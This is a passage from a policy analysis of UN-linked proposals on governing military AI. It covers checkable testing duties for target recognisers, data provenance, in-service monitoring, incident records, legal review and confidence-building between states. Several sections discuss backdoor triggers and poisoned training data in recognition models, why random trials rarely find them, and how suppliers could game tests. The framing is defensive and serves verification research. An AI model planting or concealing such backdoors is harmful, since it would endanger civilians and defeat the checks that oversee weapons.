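Control of maintenance, including retraining, received between 12 and 17 per cent of the votes in Africa and in West Asia and the Middle East, but only about 3 per cent in Europe and North America. Most of the participants who wanted this control also said they lacked the people and skills to maintain advanced systems. A buyer that insists on retraining a model itself but lacks the ability may go on using an outdated one, while relying on a foreign supplier may mean waiting for help during a war.

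The option to give suppliers a "backdoor" never received more than 4.5 per cent of the vote. In this exercise, the term meant remote access for finding new weaknesses, not a behaviour planted in a model. Participants were more willing to make suppliers disclose any weaknesses they found after a sale, which makes sense if participants feared that an enemy could also use the supplier's access.

These votes are evidence of which safeguards participants would prioritize when time is short. They don't measure participants' concern about poisoning or spoofing, because UNIDIR chose the ten safeguards and none was specifically a test against either. A low vote doesn't mean that participants thought a safeguard unimportant, as some of them pointed out.

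At every consultation except the one in Geneva, where time ran out, participants also considered what to do after an AI system caused unintended harm. They suggested suspending the system, having forensic teams look for a malfunction or outside interference, and communicating with neighbouring states. Such restraint would have helped in Puscas's border scenario, though officials might act differently in a real crisis.

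### Who was missing, and who wrote the summaries

The 2021 exercises included 75 countries, fewer than 40 per cent of UN members. In 2025 some states asked how the hosts decided whom to invite, and participants noted that certain states were absent. Afina doesn't name the absent states or list those that attended, so readers can't tell how many of the participating states build autonomous weapons or have faced them in war. Participants from Asia and the Pacific said the Pacific Islands remained underrepresented, and many states felt that the REAIM discussions had left out the defence sector. RAISE included people from every UN regional group and nationals of all five permanent members of the Security Council, though they did not necessarily speak for their governments.

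Participants in 2025 wanted to collect real examples of military AI in use, but acknowledged that secrecy made this hard. The people who know most about failures in service may be the least free to discuss them, so a meeting of many well-informed people can still produce no failure data.

UNIDIR staff wrote all of these summaries. Most of the opinions in the 2025 consultation report are anonymous, which may have encouraged candour, but phrases such as "a number of participants" do not show how many people held an opinion. *Benchmark II* names 19 speakers in its footnotes, six of them from companies and two from defence ministries, so readers can consider their interests. Still, it is often unclear whether an argument comes from a speaker or from the staff who wrote the report. For example, the passage on attacks on confidence has no footnote, although the paragraph before it credits Fawcett.

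Spain and South Korea, which have both hosted REAIM summits, paid for the consultation report. Citing participants, the report presents the recent growth of national AI strategies in Africa as a sign of REAIM's influence. The timing is consistent with this, but governments may have had other reasons to write such strategies.

The summary of the votes also makes the regions seem more alike than they were. Afina writes that, for electronic warfare, access to information, control of maintenance and consistent reliability together received a substantial share of votes in every region. In Europe and North America they received 23.3 per cent, less than the 30 per cent that three of the ten safeguards would get from random voting. She also describes support for independent third-party review as comparatively low in all regions, but in Europe and North America it received 13.3 per cent, the same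 share as consistent reliability.

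## Recommendations a state could be checked on

UNIDIR's 2025 procurement exercise showed which safeguards officials would choose when buying a weapon. The more specific a safeguard is, the easier it would be to prove later that a government had dropped it. When UNIDIR released *Known Unknowns* in 2021, its director, Robin Geiss, said the study covered "a wide range of concrete ideas for action". But even a concrete idea is hard to check if nobody has settled who must do what, and by when.

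A recommendation is checkable if it specifies who checks whether a state followed it, what evidence they see and what result counts as failure. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, the blueprint from the 2024 summit in Seoul, encourages "the development of effective legal review procedures". That clause specifies none of these, so a government could claim to have complied after holding one seminar on the subject. If a rule instead barred the use of any recogniser that made more than 20 errors on 3,000 test pictures, an auditor could establish a breach by counting the errors.

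Afina and Mannsperger report that, at UNIDIR's 2025 conference in Geneva, Kerstin Vignard and Jane Pinelis of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory distinguished "responsible AI" from "AI assurance". Responsible AI sets out what a system and the people around it should do, and AI assurance measures whether the system meets those requirements. Without assurance, nobody can verify what governments declare. But assurance can measure a system against any specification, even a harmful one, so it is useful only if the requirements are good.

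The checker also has to understand the evidence. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a 2025 position paper, argues that AI experts must be directly involved in regulating these weapons. Afina and Mannsperger write that if an armed force can't verify a developer's claim that a system is reliable, nobody is really governing its reliability. The checker might be a test office, a national auditor or a parliamentary committee. Checks by one state on another raise harder problems. A new body may not be needed, since Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) examine eight mechanisms that armed forces already use and could apply to AI.

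Few recommendations in UNIDIR's papers specify all three of who checks, what evidence they use and what result counts as failure. The duties below fill in the missing parts with illustrative numbers. A duty comes from UNIDIR's papers only where the text says so.

### Reliability, robustness and security

In 2021 Spazian and colleagues called for a significant overhaul of the techniques for testing complex autonomous systems. They considered existing techniques poor at finding vulnerabilities, rating how likely they are, and measuring reliability. They didn't specify who should carry out the overhaul or how to tell when it was complete.

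Drawing on Ben Fawcett's session in Geneva, Afina and Mannsperger divide technical validation into three kinds of test. Reliability testing checks whether a system performs as well as its maker claims. Robustness testing checks whether it still performs acceptably on inputs that differ from its training data. Security testing checks how well it resists deliberate attack. Each requires different methods and expertise, so a state that does only one gets only partial assurance.

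The heat-based recogniser, for example, could do very well in a reliability trial on mild days but fail a robustness test in simulated heat and a security test with wet netting. The engineers could fix the hot-day problem by raising the boundary from 60 to 66, but then a tank that reads 63 would pass as a truck even without netting.

A ministry could set a separate pass mark for each test:

| Test | How testers choose inputs | Illustrative failing result | What a pass leaves open |
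|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | At random, from the stated conditions of use | More than 20 errors in 3,000 trials | Other conditions, and an enemy |
| Robustness | By changing heat, snow, camera angle and so on in steps | Accuracy below 95% under any condition on an agreed list | Conditions missing from the list |
| Security | An independent team searches for inputs that cause errors | The team finds a disguise that works on more than half of the drone's passes | Disguises and triggers the team didn't find |

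UNIDIR has not proposed these numbers. Afina and Mannsperger leave open what level of reliability is enough for a military system. In *How Much Testing is Enough?*, Wojton, Avery and Simpson call this a persistent question in US defence testing and revisit a 1994 symposium on it. An inspector can still hold a state to its own pass mark if the state set it before the trials began.

### A recogniser on trial

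Suppose a ministry wants to buy an image recogniser that labels vehicles "tank" or "truck", and the supplier claims an error rate below 1 per cent. The testers run n independent trials and see no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

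If a recogniser makes no errors in 300 trials, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 3,000 error-free trials, the bound is about 0.1 per cent. The confidence level means that a recogniser with an error rate above the bound would complete that many trials without an error less than 5 per cent of the time.

Requiring 300 trials without an error is a crude rule because it also rejects good systems. A recogniser with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted 1 per cent, would pass only about 22 per cent of the time. Allowing up to 20 errors in 3,000 trials is just as strict on a recogniser with a 1 per cent error rate, but it passes the better one about 92 per cent of the time, so the extra trials mainly protect suppliers whose systems meet the standard.

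Neither bound holds after a distribution shift or when an enemy chooses the inputs. An error rate of 0.1 per cent means that the system gets one ordinary picture in 1,000 wrong. If the enemy works out which feature of that picture caused the error, it can reproduce the feature on all its tanks.

Backdoors are even harder to find with random trials. If the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 images, 3,000 random trials have about a 3 per cent chance of including it. Testers would need roughly 300,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and they might then dismiss a single error as bad luck. Security testers therefore have to search for weaknesses directly, with access to the model and its training data. A ministry could also test the team by planting backdoors in ten copies of a model and counting how many it finds. Finding eight would be encouraging, though an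 enemy's backdoor might be better hidden.

The inspector should read the dated test plan and the log of every trial, including abandoned ones. Otherwise a supplier could comply only on paper, for example by repeating the test until it goes well. Over 20 attempts, a recogniser with an error rate of 1 per cent has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one run of 300 trials without an error. A supplier could also count video frames as separate trials. If 300 frames show only 30 vehicles, and the recogniser gets each vehicle either right in every frame or wrong in every frame, there are only 30 trials and the bound is 9.5 per cent.

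A supplier might also run every trial in a simulator. Cummings concludes from self-driving cars that real-world testing is essential for finding hidden failures. She wants governments to invest in physical test ranges for AI and develop standard protocols together. A rule could require at least 1,000 of the 3,000 trials to use real vehicles outdoors. That would make the simulator's errors easier to detect, but it would raise the cost considerably for a small state.

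In the United States, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, already checks part of this. It must assess whether the operational and live-fire testing of programmes under its oversight was adequate, and comment on the facilities and funding available. That assessment would not cover a drone programme outside its oversight. The US defence department's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), which covers the developmental testing of autonomous systems, also warns that requirements for how such a system should behave are often "untestable, or poorly defined". A test office can't find that a weapon failed a requirement if it's unclear what would meet it.

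### Where the data came from

Two UNIDIR researchers, Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément, made the most detailed proposal on data provenance in CIGI's *Bytes and Battles* (2024). The publisher is the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, so this isn't formally a UNIDIR publication. They list twelve questions that would help make data traceable:

- Where do the data come from, who collected them, and why?
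- What methods and parameters did the collectors use?
- Has anyone processed the data, and how?
- What cleaning and quality checks have they gone through?
- How has the holder stored them?
- Has anyone sold them, and on what terms? Will anyone sell them to others?
- Which laws apply, and who owns the data?
- Has anyone already used them to train an AI model?

Afina and Grand-Clément offer these as points to consider. A ministry could make them binding by writing them into its contracts and requiring suppliers to address them for each batch of data before training begins. The supplier would also record a digital fingerprint of every file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector could then pick 300 training pictures at random and ask the supplier to trace each one to its source. A single picture without a source, or with a fingerprint that doesn't match, would count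 as a failure.

If the supplier traces all 300, the arithmetic from the trials puts the untraceable share below about 1 per cent. In a collection of a million pictures, that could still leave nearly 10,000 untraceable ones, far more than the few hundred that might be enough to plant a backdoor. The sample is therefore a good test of whether the supplier keeps honest records but a weak test for sabotage. Tracing can also miss a picture poisoned by its own photographer, because the picture's history can be complete and accurate.

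The easiest way to comply on paper is to answer every question with "commercial source", which is tempting because developers often start from a model that someone else has trained. Yuyin Liu of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association told the Geneva conference that Project Maven, an American programme launched in 2017 to analyse drone footage, reportedly began with a commercial image-recognition algorithm available online. A ministry that did the same today might know all about its own footage but almost nothing about the images used to train the original model. Allowing the answer "unknown" and requiring a named official to accept the risk in writing would be more honest. Afina and Grand-Clément suggest that a state might appoint a chief AI data officer, who could be that official.

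Federated learning creates another gap because the data stay with their separate holders. According to Afina and Mannsperger, frontline forces now use it to train AI locally without revealing where they are. An inspector at headquarters would have no central collection to sample, so each unit would have to keep its own records.

Afina and Grand-Clément support their case for traceability with an example from 2020. Google's image-labelling service identified a gun in a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, but an electronic device in the same picture with a fair-skinned hand. An image-recognition system with this bias could endanger civilians. But a provenance record might not have revealed the bias, since a list of sources doesn't show what a model will learn from them. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, exposed the error by comparing the service's outputs. Provenance records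 would be more useful afterwards, to help engineers find and replace the training pictures responsible.

UNIDIR's research also suggests "red-teaming" data, which means having a team attack it on purpose. A ministry could change 100 labels in a copy of its training set and give its data staff a week to find them. If the staff found 40, the ministry could roughly estimate how much crude tampering it was missing.

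Afina and Grand-Clément compare the military data strategies of Canada, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. They find that all four stress security and trustworthiness, though the Netherlands and the United States acknowledge in theirs that they still lacked policies on practices such as labelling. Each Dutch command governs its own data, so an inspector would at least know whom to ask. Afina and Mannsperger add that the ministry has less control where companies own the infrastructure that carries the data.

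The European Union's AI Act has an article on data governance for high-risk systems, which covers how developers prepare training data and check for bias, but the Act generally excludes military systems. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* argues that such exemptions leave much military data ungoverned, and the group wants data protection in a binding treaty. A government could copy the article into its defence contracts without waiting for a treaty.

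### Stated limits on use

A trial result is useful to a commander only if she knows which conditions it covers. Vignard and Pinelis argued in Geneva that a system assured for one context needs a new assurance case (a documented argument that it is fit for its purpose) before anyone uses it in another. Spazian and colleagues list the restrictions that a state develops for a system during testing and review among the things that should inform decisions about human control.

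Together these recommendations come close to a checkable duty, but they lack a written list of conditions and someone to compare it with actual missions. For the heat-based recogniser, missions might be limited to days when the weather adds no more than 10 to each reading, since the recogniser labels all trucks correctly up to that point. An inspector could compare mission logs with weather records. A mission on a day when the weather added 15, without a new assurance case signed beforehand, would be a breach even if nothing went wrong.

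A ministry could try to avoid breaches by setting very broad limits, such as "land operations in all weathers". The inspector can then ask for trials that cover every condition within those limits. If five conditions, such as temperature and camera angle, each have four levels, they can combine in 1,024 ways, and running 300 trials of each combination would take more than 300,000 trials. A ministry that has to pay for them has a good reason to set narrower limits. In practice, testers would sample the combinations, but they would have to justify the ones they left out.

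An enemy who learns the limits could also exploit them by attacking on the hottest days or moving to terrain that the list excludes. This is a reason to show the list only to inspectors with the right clearance, but the public would then have to rely on the inspectors' judgement of whether the limits were sensible.

The 2023 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons has a similar duty. It requires systems to keep their attacks within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match what commanders and operators intend, and to stop or seek further instructions if they can't. The 2012 version, however, let officials waive parts of the approval process for an "urgent military operational need". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) points out that the directive didn't define this phrase, which left it open to broad interpretation. Because nearly every need looks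 urgent in wartime, a parliament could at least require the ministry to report how many waivers it grants and how long each lasts.

### Monitoring in service

Testing before deployment can't show when a system has begun to fail in the field. The two Oslo researchers presented their framework, ACTS (auditable, controllable, transparent and secure), in Geneva, and UNIDIR's Afina and Mannsperger report it with approval. To be auditable under ACTS, a system needs records of its data sources, model versions and performance, and checks that continue after deployment. To be secure, it should "fail loudly", alerting people as soon as something unusual happens.

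The simplest check is on model versions. The researchers gave the example of a trading firm that installed a software update on only seven of its eight servers, then began live trading without an automated check that the installation was complete. The result was catastrophic within 45 minutes. An armed force could make the same mistake with a hundred drones. If each drone logged its model's fingerprint before take-off, an inspector could sort the list to find every drone with the wrong version, without needing to know whether any label was right.

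Measuring errors is much harder. Suppose the recogniser normally gets 5 per cent of labels wrong, and a change in the enemy's vehicles raises this to 15 per cent. If analysts check 100 labels against the truth and raise an alarm at 10 or more errors, they will catch the change about 94 per cent of the time and get a false alarm about 3 per cent of the time when nothing has changed. A force that checked a new batch every week would get one or two false alarms a year, which seems tolerable. With only 20 labels and an alarm at two or more errors, it would catch the change 82 per cent of the time but get a false alarm 26 per cent of the time when nothing has changed.

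This depends on having those 100 true labels, and it isn't obvious where they would come from in combat. Soldiers can inspect a wreck if they reach it, and another drone may get a closer look. If a force can verify one label in 20, it needs 2,000 vehicles to get 100 true labels. At 50 vehicles a day this takes 40 days, and by then the enemy may have changed its methods again.

The labels a force can verify are also a biased sample, because soldiers are far more likely to examine a vehicle they have struck than one left alone because the recogniser classified it as a truck. If the enemy has started to hide its tanks under wet netting, the new errors are all missed tanks. None of these will be among the wrecks, so the monitor could show excellent performance throughout the assault.

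Using the operators' judgements as true labels can make matters worse. Suppose operators accept 80 per cent of wrong labels, because they trust the system too much, and never reject a right one. A true error rate of 15 per cent will then appear in the records as 3 per cent, and the alarm will sound about once in a thousand batches.

An armed force could get some reliable labels by regularly driving its own tanks and trucks past its own drones, because it knows what these vehicles are. The drones would film them in the drones' usual weather and terrain. A duty to record 100 such passes a month would be easy to check. The recordings would reveal errors caused by a dirty lens, a hot season or a bad update, but probably not those caused by a change in the enemy's disguises.

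A warning about conditions outside the tested range needs no true labels, but it can't show whether the unusual inputs are causing errors.

A state could technically comply by installing the alarm and then ignoring it, or by raising the threshold after a few false alarms. To prevent this, the duty could require a named commander to suspend the system within 24 hours of an alarm or sign a reason for not doing so. The inspector would compare the alarm log with those decisions and with every change to the threshold.

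It is unclear from published documents how much of this armed forces already do. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), which draws mainly on American, British and NATO sources, mentions continuous authorisation to operate, in which officials keep a system's approval under review instead of renewing it at long intervals. It cautions that public documents overstate formal frameworks and understate informal practice, and that classified programmes may already fill some of the gaps.

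### Records of incidents

In Geneva, Drexx Laggui of the Philippine government's cybercrime centre described the evidence an investigator would want after an AI system causes harm. It starts with procurement and covers the contract documents, the test results, the record of how engineers handled known problems, the training data and the source code, including third-party components. The obstacles he saw were secrecy and logs so long that people need other AI systems to read them. Afina and Mannsperger conclude that accountability depends on building explainability into the system from the start.

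That conclusion seems too strong for a target recogniser. If the force keeps the picture, the exact version of the model and the output, an investigator can run the same picture through the model again and confirm what it did. She can also change the picture, for example by removing a yellow square from a turret, and see whether the label changes. An explanation would help her find the cause faster. At 5 megabytes a picture, 10,000 engagements would take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Laggui's concern about unreadable logs applies more to large language models.

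A state could therefore be required to keep a record of every engagement, containing the sensor picture, the model's fingerprint and output, the position the drone computed and what the operator did. An inspector would choose 20 engagements from the ammunition accounts, which a different part of the force keeps, and ask for their records. The state would fail the check if any record were missing without a documented reason. One valid reason would be that jamming stopped a loitering weapon from transmitting its record before it hit the target, since the impact destroys its memory.

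The ammunition accounts matter because a force that records only "incidents" can comply by declaring very few. A commander who believes a strike hit a tank has no incident to report. The state could instead investigate one strike in 20 at random, whether or not anyone complained. With 400 strikes a year, it would investigate 20. If 10 per cent of the strikes hit the wrong target, the sample would have about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Investigators would still have to recognise the mistake, which may be impossible in territory they can't enter.

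A state should also keep the records after the weapon leaves service. At the conference, Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross pointed out that little guidance covers AI systems that a state retires or sells. Afina and Mannsperger add that the forensic records of these systems may still matter to later investigations. Argüello (2026) notes that General Assembly resolution 80/58 counts decommissioning as part of an AI system's life cycle, and sees this as a basis for treating auditability and incident response as matters of governance. The resolution sets no retention period. A state could set its own, perhaps 20 years, and an inspector could check compliance by asking for the records of a drone that left service long ago.

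Armed forces have experience with parts of this duty. The US Air Force publishes accident investigation reports on its most serious aircraft losses, including drones. But those investigations start from a crash, so a drone that strikes the wrong truck and returns undamaged may never trigger one. *Trust by Design?* (2025), another CIGI publication, calls for protocols by which states such as the United States and China would notify each other of incidents. Those notices could be no more reliable than each state's own records.

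### Legal review of new weapons

Of the six matters, legal review has the firmest basis in existing law. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reports that states described or referred to such reviews and indicated that these, including follow-up reviews, also apply to AI. The treaty doesn't require states to publish the results, and Spazian and colleagues report that members of the GGE on LAWS saw secrecy and differing national practices as reasons why reviews aren't uniform.

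According to Spazian and colleagues, reviewers of an autonomous weapon would have to compare the test environment with the place of use, measure the system's reliability, identify what could make it fail, including hostile data, and model the effects of those failures. They would also have to judge whether the people using it could anticipate problems or respond in time. This is UNIDIR's most complete proposal on any of the six matters, and a state could use it almost as a table of contents for its reviews. An inspector could then check whether a review had a chapter on hostile data, but not whether the chapter was any good, from the heading alone.

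A stricter duty would require the review to cite the trials behind every claim, list untested conditions, and be signed and dated before the weapon's first use. The review would also record the fingerprint of the model that the lawyers examined. The state would be in breach if the model on the deployed drone had a different fingerprint and no follow-up review existed.

Developers could avoid follow-up reviews by calling every retrained model a minor update. Spazian and colleagues expect some reviews to need regular revision but don't specify what should trigger it. A state could run the old and new models on the same 3,000 pictures and require a full review if more than 30 labels change. Comparing average accuracy wouldn't be enough because it could miss new errors, including some involving ambulances. If each model makes 60 errors but they share only 20 of them, both are 98 per cent accurate,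 but 80 labels have changed.

A weapon that keeps learning during a mission would reach this trigger at unpredictable times. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* concludes that nobody can test such software exhaustively. A state that takes reviews seriously would probably have to freeze the model before each mission, retrain it at base and compare the versions before the weapon flew again. The state would then adapt to the enemy somewhat more slowly. Participants in the UN's 2025 dialogues warned that competition between states may create pressure to field systems before testing and governance catch up, and a commander who is losing drones every day will feel that pressure strongly.

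A ministry also has a perverse incentive to review a weapon less thoroughly, because doing so could reduce its responsibility. Spazian and colleagues explain that an armed force isn't required to take a data failure into account on a mission if its review gave no specific reason to expect one. A list of untested conditions would partly correct this incentive, because a commander who sends the drone into one of them can no longer claim that nothing suggested a risk. The reviewers would also need some protection from the officials who want the weapon approved, such as a right to send an unfavourable review directly to the minister.

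## Recommendations that cannot yet be checked

A government could adopt all those six duties alone, using inspectors who hold its own security clearances. Many of UNIDIR's other proposals depend on agreement between states, or on words such as "appropriate" and "robust" that each state can interpret for itself. As written, nobody could check whether a state had followed these proposals.

### What the wording leaves out

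*Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020) studies how arms control might apply to AI that helps commanders make decisions. It recommends that national directives contain "clear and shared definitions of concepts", but doesn't specify whose definition would settle a dispute if two allied ministries published clear but conflicting ones.

States also have reasons to disagree. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, describes how the GGE on LAWS tried in 2025 to characterise the weapons it was discussing. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal", which most states wanted to drop. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, while most others thought "select" already included "identify". Bruun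 and colleagues trace these disputes to each state's interest in how many weapons a future instrument would cover. The owner of the radar-hunting loitering weapon might argue that it detects a signal without identifying anything. If that argument succeeded, no duty attached to the definition would apply to the weapon.

Nobody has set the "appropriate level" of predictability that Holland Michel asked about in 2020, so a state can't fall short of it. The GGE's draft text has the same problem with "context-appropriate human control and judgment", a term most states endorsed in 2025. Suppose a ministry decides that one operator can appropriately supervise 40 drones. If each drone raises three alarms an hour, the operator has 30 seconds for each alarm. Another government might think this far too short, but it couldn't use the term to prove its case. A checkable rule would require the ministry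 to record, before deployment, the minimum time an operator must have for each alarm.

Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) call for "extensive training programmes" and "AI-literate officers" in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. A ministry could show that 2,000 soldiers had attended a course without knowing whether any of them could spot a false target. The same recommendation includes exercises with adversarial action, which are easier to turn into a test. An examiner could plant 50 wrong labels among 500 and require each operator to reject at least 40 of the wrong ones. The operator should also have to accept most of the correct labels, or someone who rejected everything would pass.

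The 2025 recommendation on dialogue is worded even more loosely. It is for regional groups to "exchange lessons and possibly align their approaches", so a meeting that aligned nothing would satisfy it. Persi Paoli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that talks between governments are often valuable more for the networks they build than for their substance. This is plausible, since an officer in a crisis may be glad to know whom to call, but an inspector could confirm only that the meeting took place.

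### The ten steps of the 2025 road map

For each step of the road map, the researchers state who should do what and why. They don't set deadlines, say how much would be enough or name anyone to check that it's done.

| Step | Status | What someone could check, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A UN process on military AI | General by nature | No single state fails if the process never starts |
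| 2. Discussion in regional bodies | Checkable with added detail | A named body, a date and a text to adopt |
| 3. Dialogue between regions | General by nature | No required result |
| 4. A national strategy on AI in defence | Checkable now | Whether the strategy exists and covers the topics in the road map |
| 5. Permanent governance bodies and reviews | Checkable now | Whether a body exists, though not whether it can stop a project |
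| 6. Transparency and accountability | Checkable with added detail | A definition of "incident", and an outsider to judge claims of secrecy |
| 7. Data governance and quality | Checkable with added detail | A measure of "high-quality, representative" data |
| 8. Management over the whole life cycle | Checkable with added detail | Required tests, pass marks and a list of updates that require retesting |
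| 9. Training | Checkable with added detail | A test that operators have to pass |
| 10. Revised operational guidelines | Checkable with added detail | A list of documents and a deadline for revising them |

The two steps that can be checked now are the least directly connected to the weapon itself. A government could publish a strategy and appoint a steering committee within a few months while its target recogniser still mislabelled trucks on hot afternoons. A strict auditor might not accept even step 5, because its wording would allow a committee with no power to refuse a project.

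Steps 6, 7 and 8 are the most relevant to data failures, and the duties already described for trials, data sources and incident records could supply most of the detail they lack. Step 8 is also addressed to "defence organizations and contractors" together, so if nobody retests a model after an update, the ministry and the supplier can blame each other. Assigning each test to one of them would fix this without new technology.

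### Why states struggle to check each other

A foreign inspector, unlike a domestic one, usually cannot read secret files or return the next morning without warning, and software makes this problem worse.

Inspectors of physical weapons can count missiles and monitor transfers, as Persi Paoli and colleagues explain in their 2020 study. Software is much easier to copy, hide and replace. Suppose a state has 1,000 drones and 50 of them run a model it hasn't declared. Inspectors who examine 60 drones at random have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50. But if the state gets a day's notice and can load the declared model onto the whole fleet in ten minutes, the inspectors will find no undeclared model, and the state can restore it after they leave.

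Test results are also sensitive. A report that a recogniser finds 97 per cent of tanks in open country and 60 per cent under wet netting would show a rival how good the system is and that wet netting makes tanks harder for it to find. Publishing only the average would reveal less, but a neighbour worried about accidents needs to know where the system fails. Even a demonstration carries some risk, because an inspector might use the recogniser's outputs to train a substitute model, as Papernot and colleagues did.

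Disclosing a weakness helps a rival exploit it, so a state has a respectable reason to keep quiet about its failures. A careless state can give the same reason, and other governments can't easily tell which states are careless.

There is also no supreme authority to settle a dispute over compliance. Russia and the United States accused each other of breaking the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, even though those missiles were large physical objects whose ranges each side could try to measure. The treaty ended in 2019.

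Persi Paoli and colleagues still think intangible technology can be verified where a binding treaty supports it, and they cite spot checks and risk assessment in the chemical and biological fields. The biological example is weak because negotiations on a protocol with inspections collapsed in 2001, after a group of government experts had examined 21 possible verification measures. Inspectors under the chemical treaty can take a sample and identify a banned substance in it, but no comparable laboratory test can establish that a model will never mistake a bus for a tank.

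One of their proposals avoids some of these obstacles. A state could publish how it conducts legal reviews, tests systems and protects data, without publishing the results. This would not reveal how camouflage netting affects its recognition system. Other states could compare its procedures with their own, but they would have to trust that it follows the procedures it publishes.

### Confidence-building measures

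Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, describes a deadlock in global talks on military AI and presents confidence-building measures as a more promising tool. States can adopt these measures voluntarily and decide what to reveal.

UNIDIR approached confidence-building measures in stages. In a 2022 framing paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas planned to map the risks first and then look for measures. Her 2023 taxonomy completed the mapping, so it deliberately offered no measures. She then looked for measures in her 2024 report, also titled *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. UNIDIR's summary of that report still describes conversations about future measures as beginning to take shape.

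The road map followed a year later with four options: voluntary exchanges of information, notice of "certain AI-enabled exercises or deployments", joint groups of technical experts, and a mechanism for reporting incidents and near-misses. It does not set the threshold needed to determine which exercises or deployments call for notice. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker and Reddie, 2023), the proceedings of a separate workshop, also includes incident sharing, along with crisis hotlines.

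Older agreements have such thresholds. The Vienna Document 2011 covers the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia and the United States. It requires advance notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops, a number that other states can try to estimate. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto argues that states inside and outside the OSCE region should draw on the Vienna Document for measures on military AI. Members of the Hague Code of Conduct give notice before they launch ballistic missiles, and satellites can detect an unannounced launch.

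A foreign observer can count 200 drones at an exercise but can't see which select their own targets. States could therefore agree to give notice of any exercise with more than 100 uncrewed aircraft, whatever software they run. The rule would cover many harmless exercises and miss a small but highly autonomous one, but a neighbour could detect a breach from outside.

This would also ease a tension in *Modernizing Arms Control*. Persi Paoli and colleagues borrow the OSCE's list of eleven characteristics of successful confidence-building measures, one of which is that others can verify them. They also favour "softer" tools in the short term, though they concede that these may be hard to verify. A voluntary measure can be soft and still verifiable if it concerns something other states can see.

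### Notifying a neighbour of a spoofing incident

Suppose an unarmed surveillance drone follows a false satellite navigation signal and flies two kilometres into a neighbouring country, much as in Puscas's border scenario. Its owner wants to explain what happened before the neighbour retaliates.

| Claim | What the owner could disclose | What others could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The drone crossed the border | Its type, and the time and place | The crossing, from the neighbour's radar |
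| It carried no weapons | A description of its load | The load, if the neighbour recovers the drone |
| Someone was sending false signals | The time and area of the interference | Interference, from airliners' false positions or other receivers |
| The signals caused the crossing | Satellite and inertial logs | Whether the logs fit the radar track, but not whether they are genuine |
| Nobody ordered the crossing | The flight plan | Very little |

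If the logs are genuine, the satellite positions should follow the planned route, while the inertial record should roughly match the neighbour's radar track. Such logs would be good evidence of spoofing if the owner were honest. But an owner who had sent the drone across on purpose would also know its real track, and could write a false satellite log to support a claim of spoofing.

Recordings by third parties are more convincing because the owner can't edit them. They aren't conclusive either, since a weak transmitter aimed at one drone might not affect an airliner far above it. A determined intruder could even run its own spoofer as an alibi.

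The notice also has to arrive quickly, because a drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in a minute. Its owner may not have noticed the spoofing, so the neighbour's radar crew may well know first. A deadline that ran from the crossing would put honest owners in breach if they hadn't yet noticed the problem. If it ran from discovery, a dishonest owner could lie about when that happened.

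A hotline would handle this better. The neighbour would call as soon as it detected an unknown aircraft on radar, and the owner would have 15 minutes to say whether the drone was its own and whether it was armed. Fifteen minutes may be too long if the drone is heading for a city, so the hotline could not replace ordinary air defence.

The owner may also hesitate to name spoofing as the cause, because an attacker often has to guess whether a false signal worked, and the notice would confirm that it did. Sending the notice privately wouldn't help if the neighbour was the attacker, which is quite possible near a contested border.

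States could deal with this by letting the owner choose whether to explain why the drone's navigation failed. The owner would still have to acknowledge the drone, describe its load and agree on what happens to it. The neighbour could prove a breach with its own radar record and the hotline's call log, without seeing any of the owner's software. Other states would learn little about which receivers fail, although collective learning is one of the reasons Persi Paoli and colleagues give for reporting incidents. Allies could still share those details among themselves.

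This approach would work less well for poisoned data. If a drone attacks a bus because someone changed the drone's training labels, other states can see the wreck, but only the owner and its suppliers can examine the labels. Other states could therefore check whether the owner had met a duty to report the strike, but would have to rely almost entirely on the owner's honesty for a duty to report the poisoning.

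### Where the talks stood at the end of 2026

The GGE's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. According to Bruun and colleagues, 42 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons said in September 2025 that they were ready to move towards negotiations. Others thought existing law was enough.

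The Convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the GGE received two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could still be a binding protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in a resolution that a General Assembly committee approved in October.

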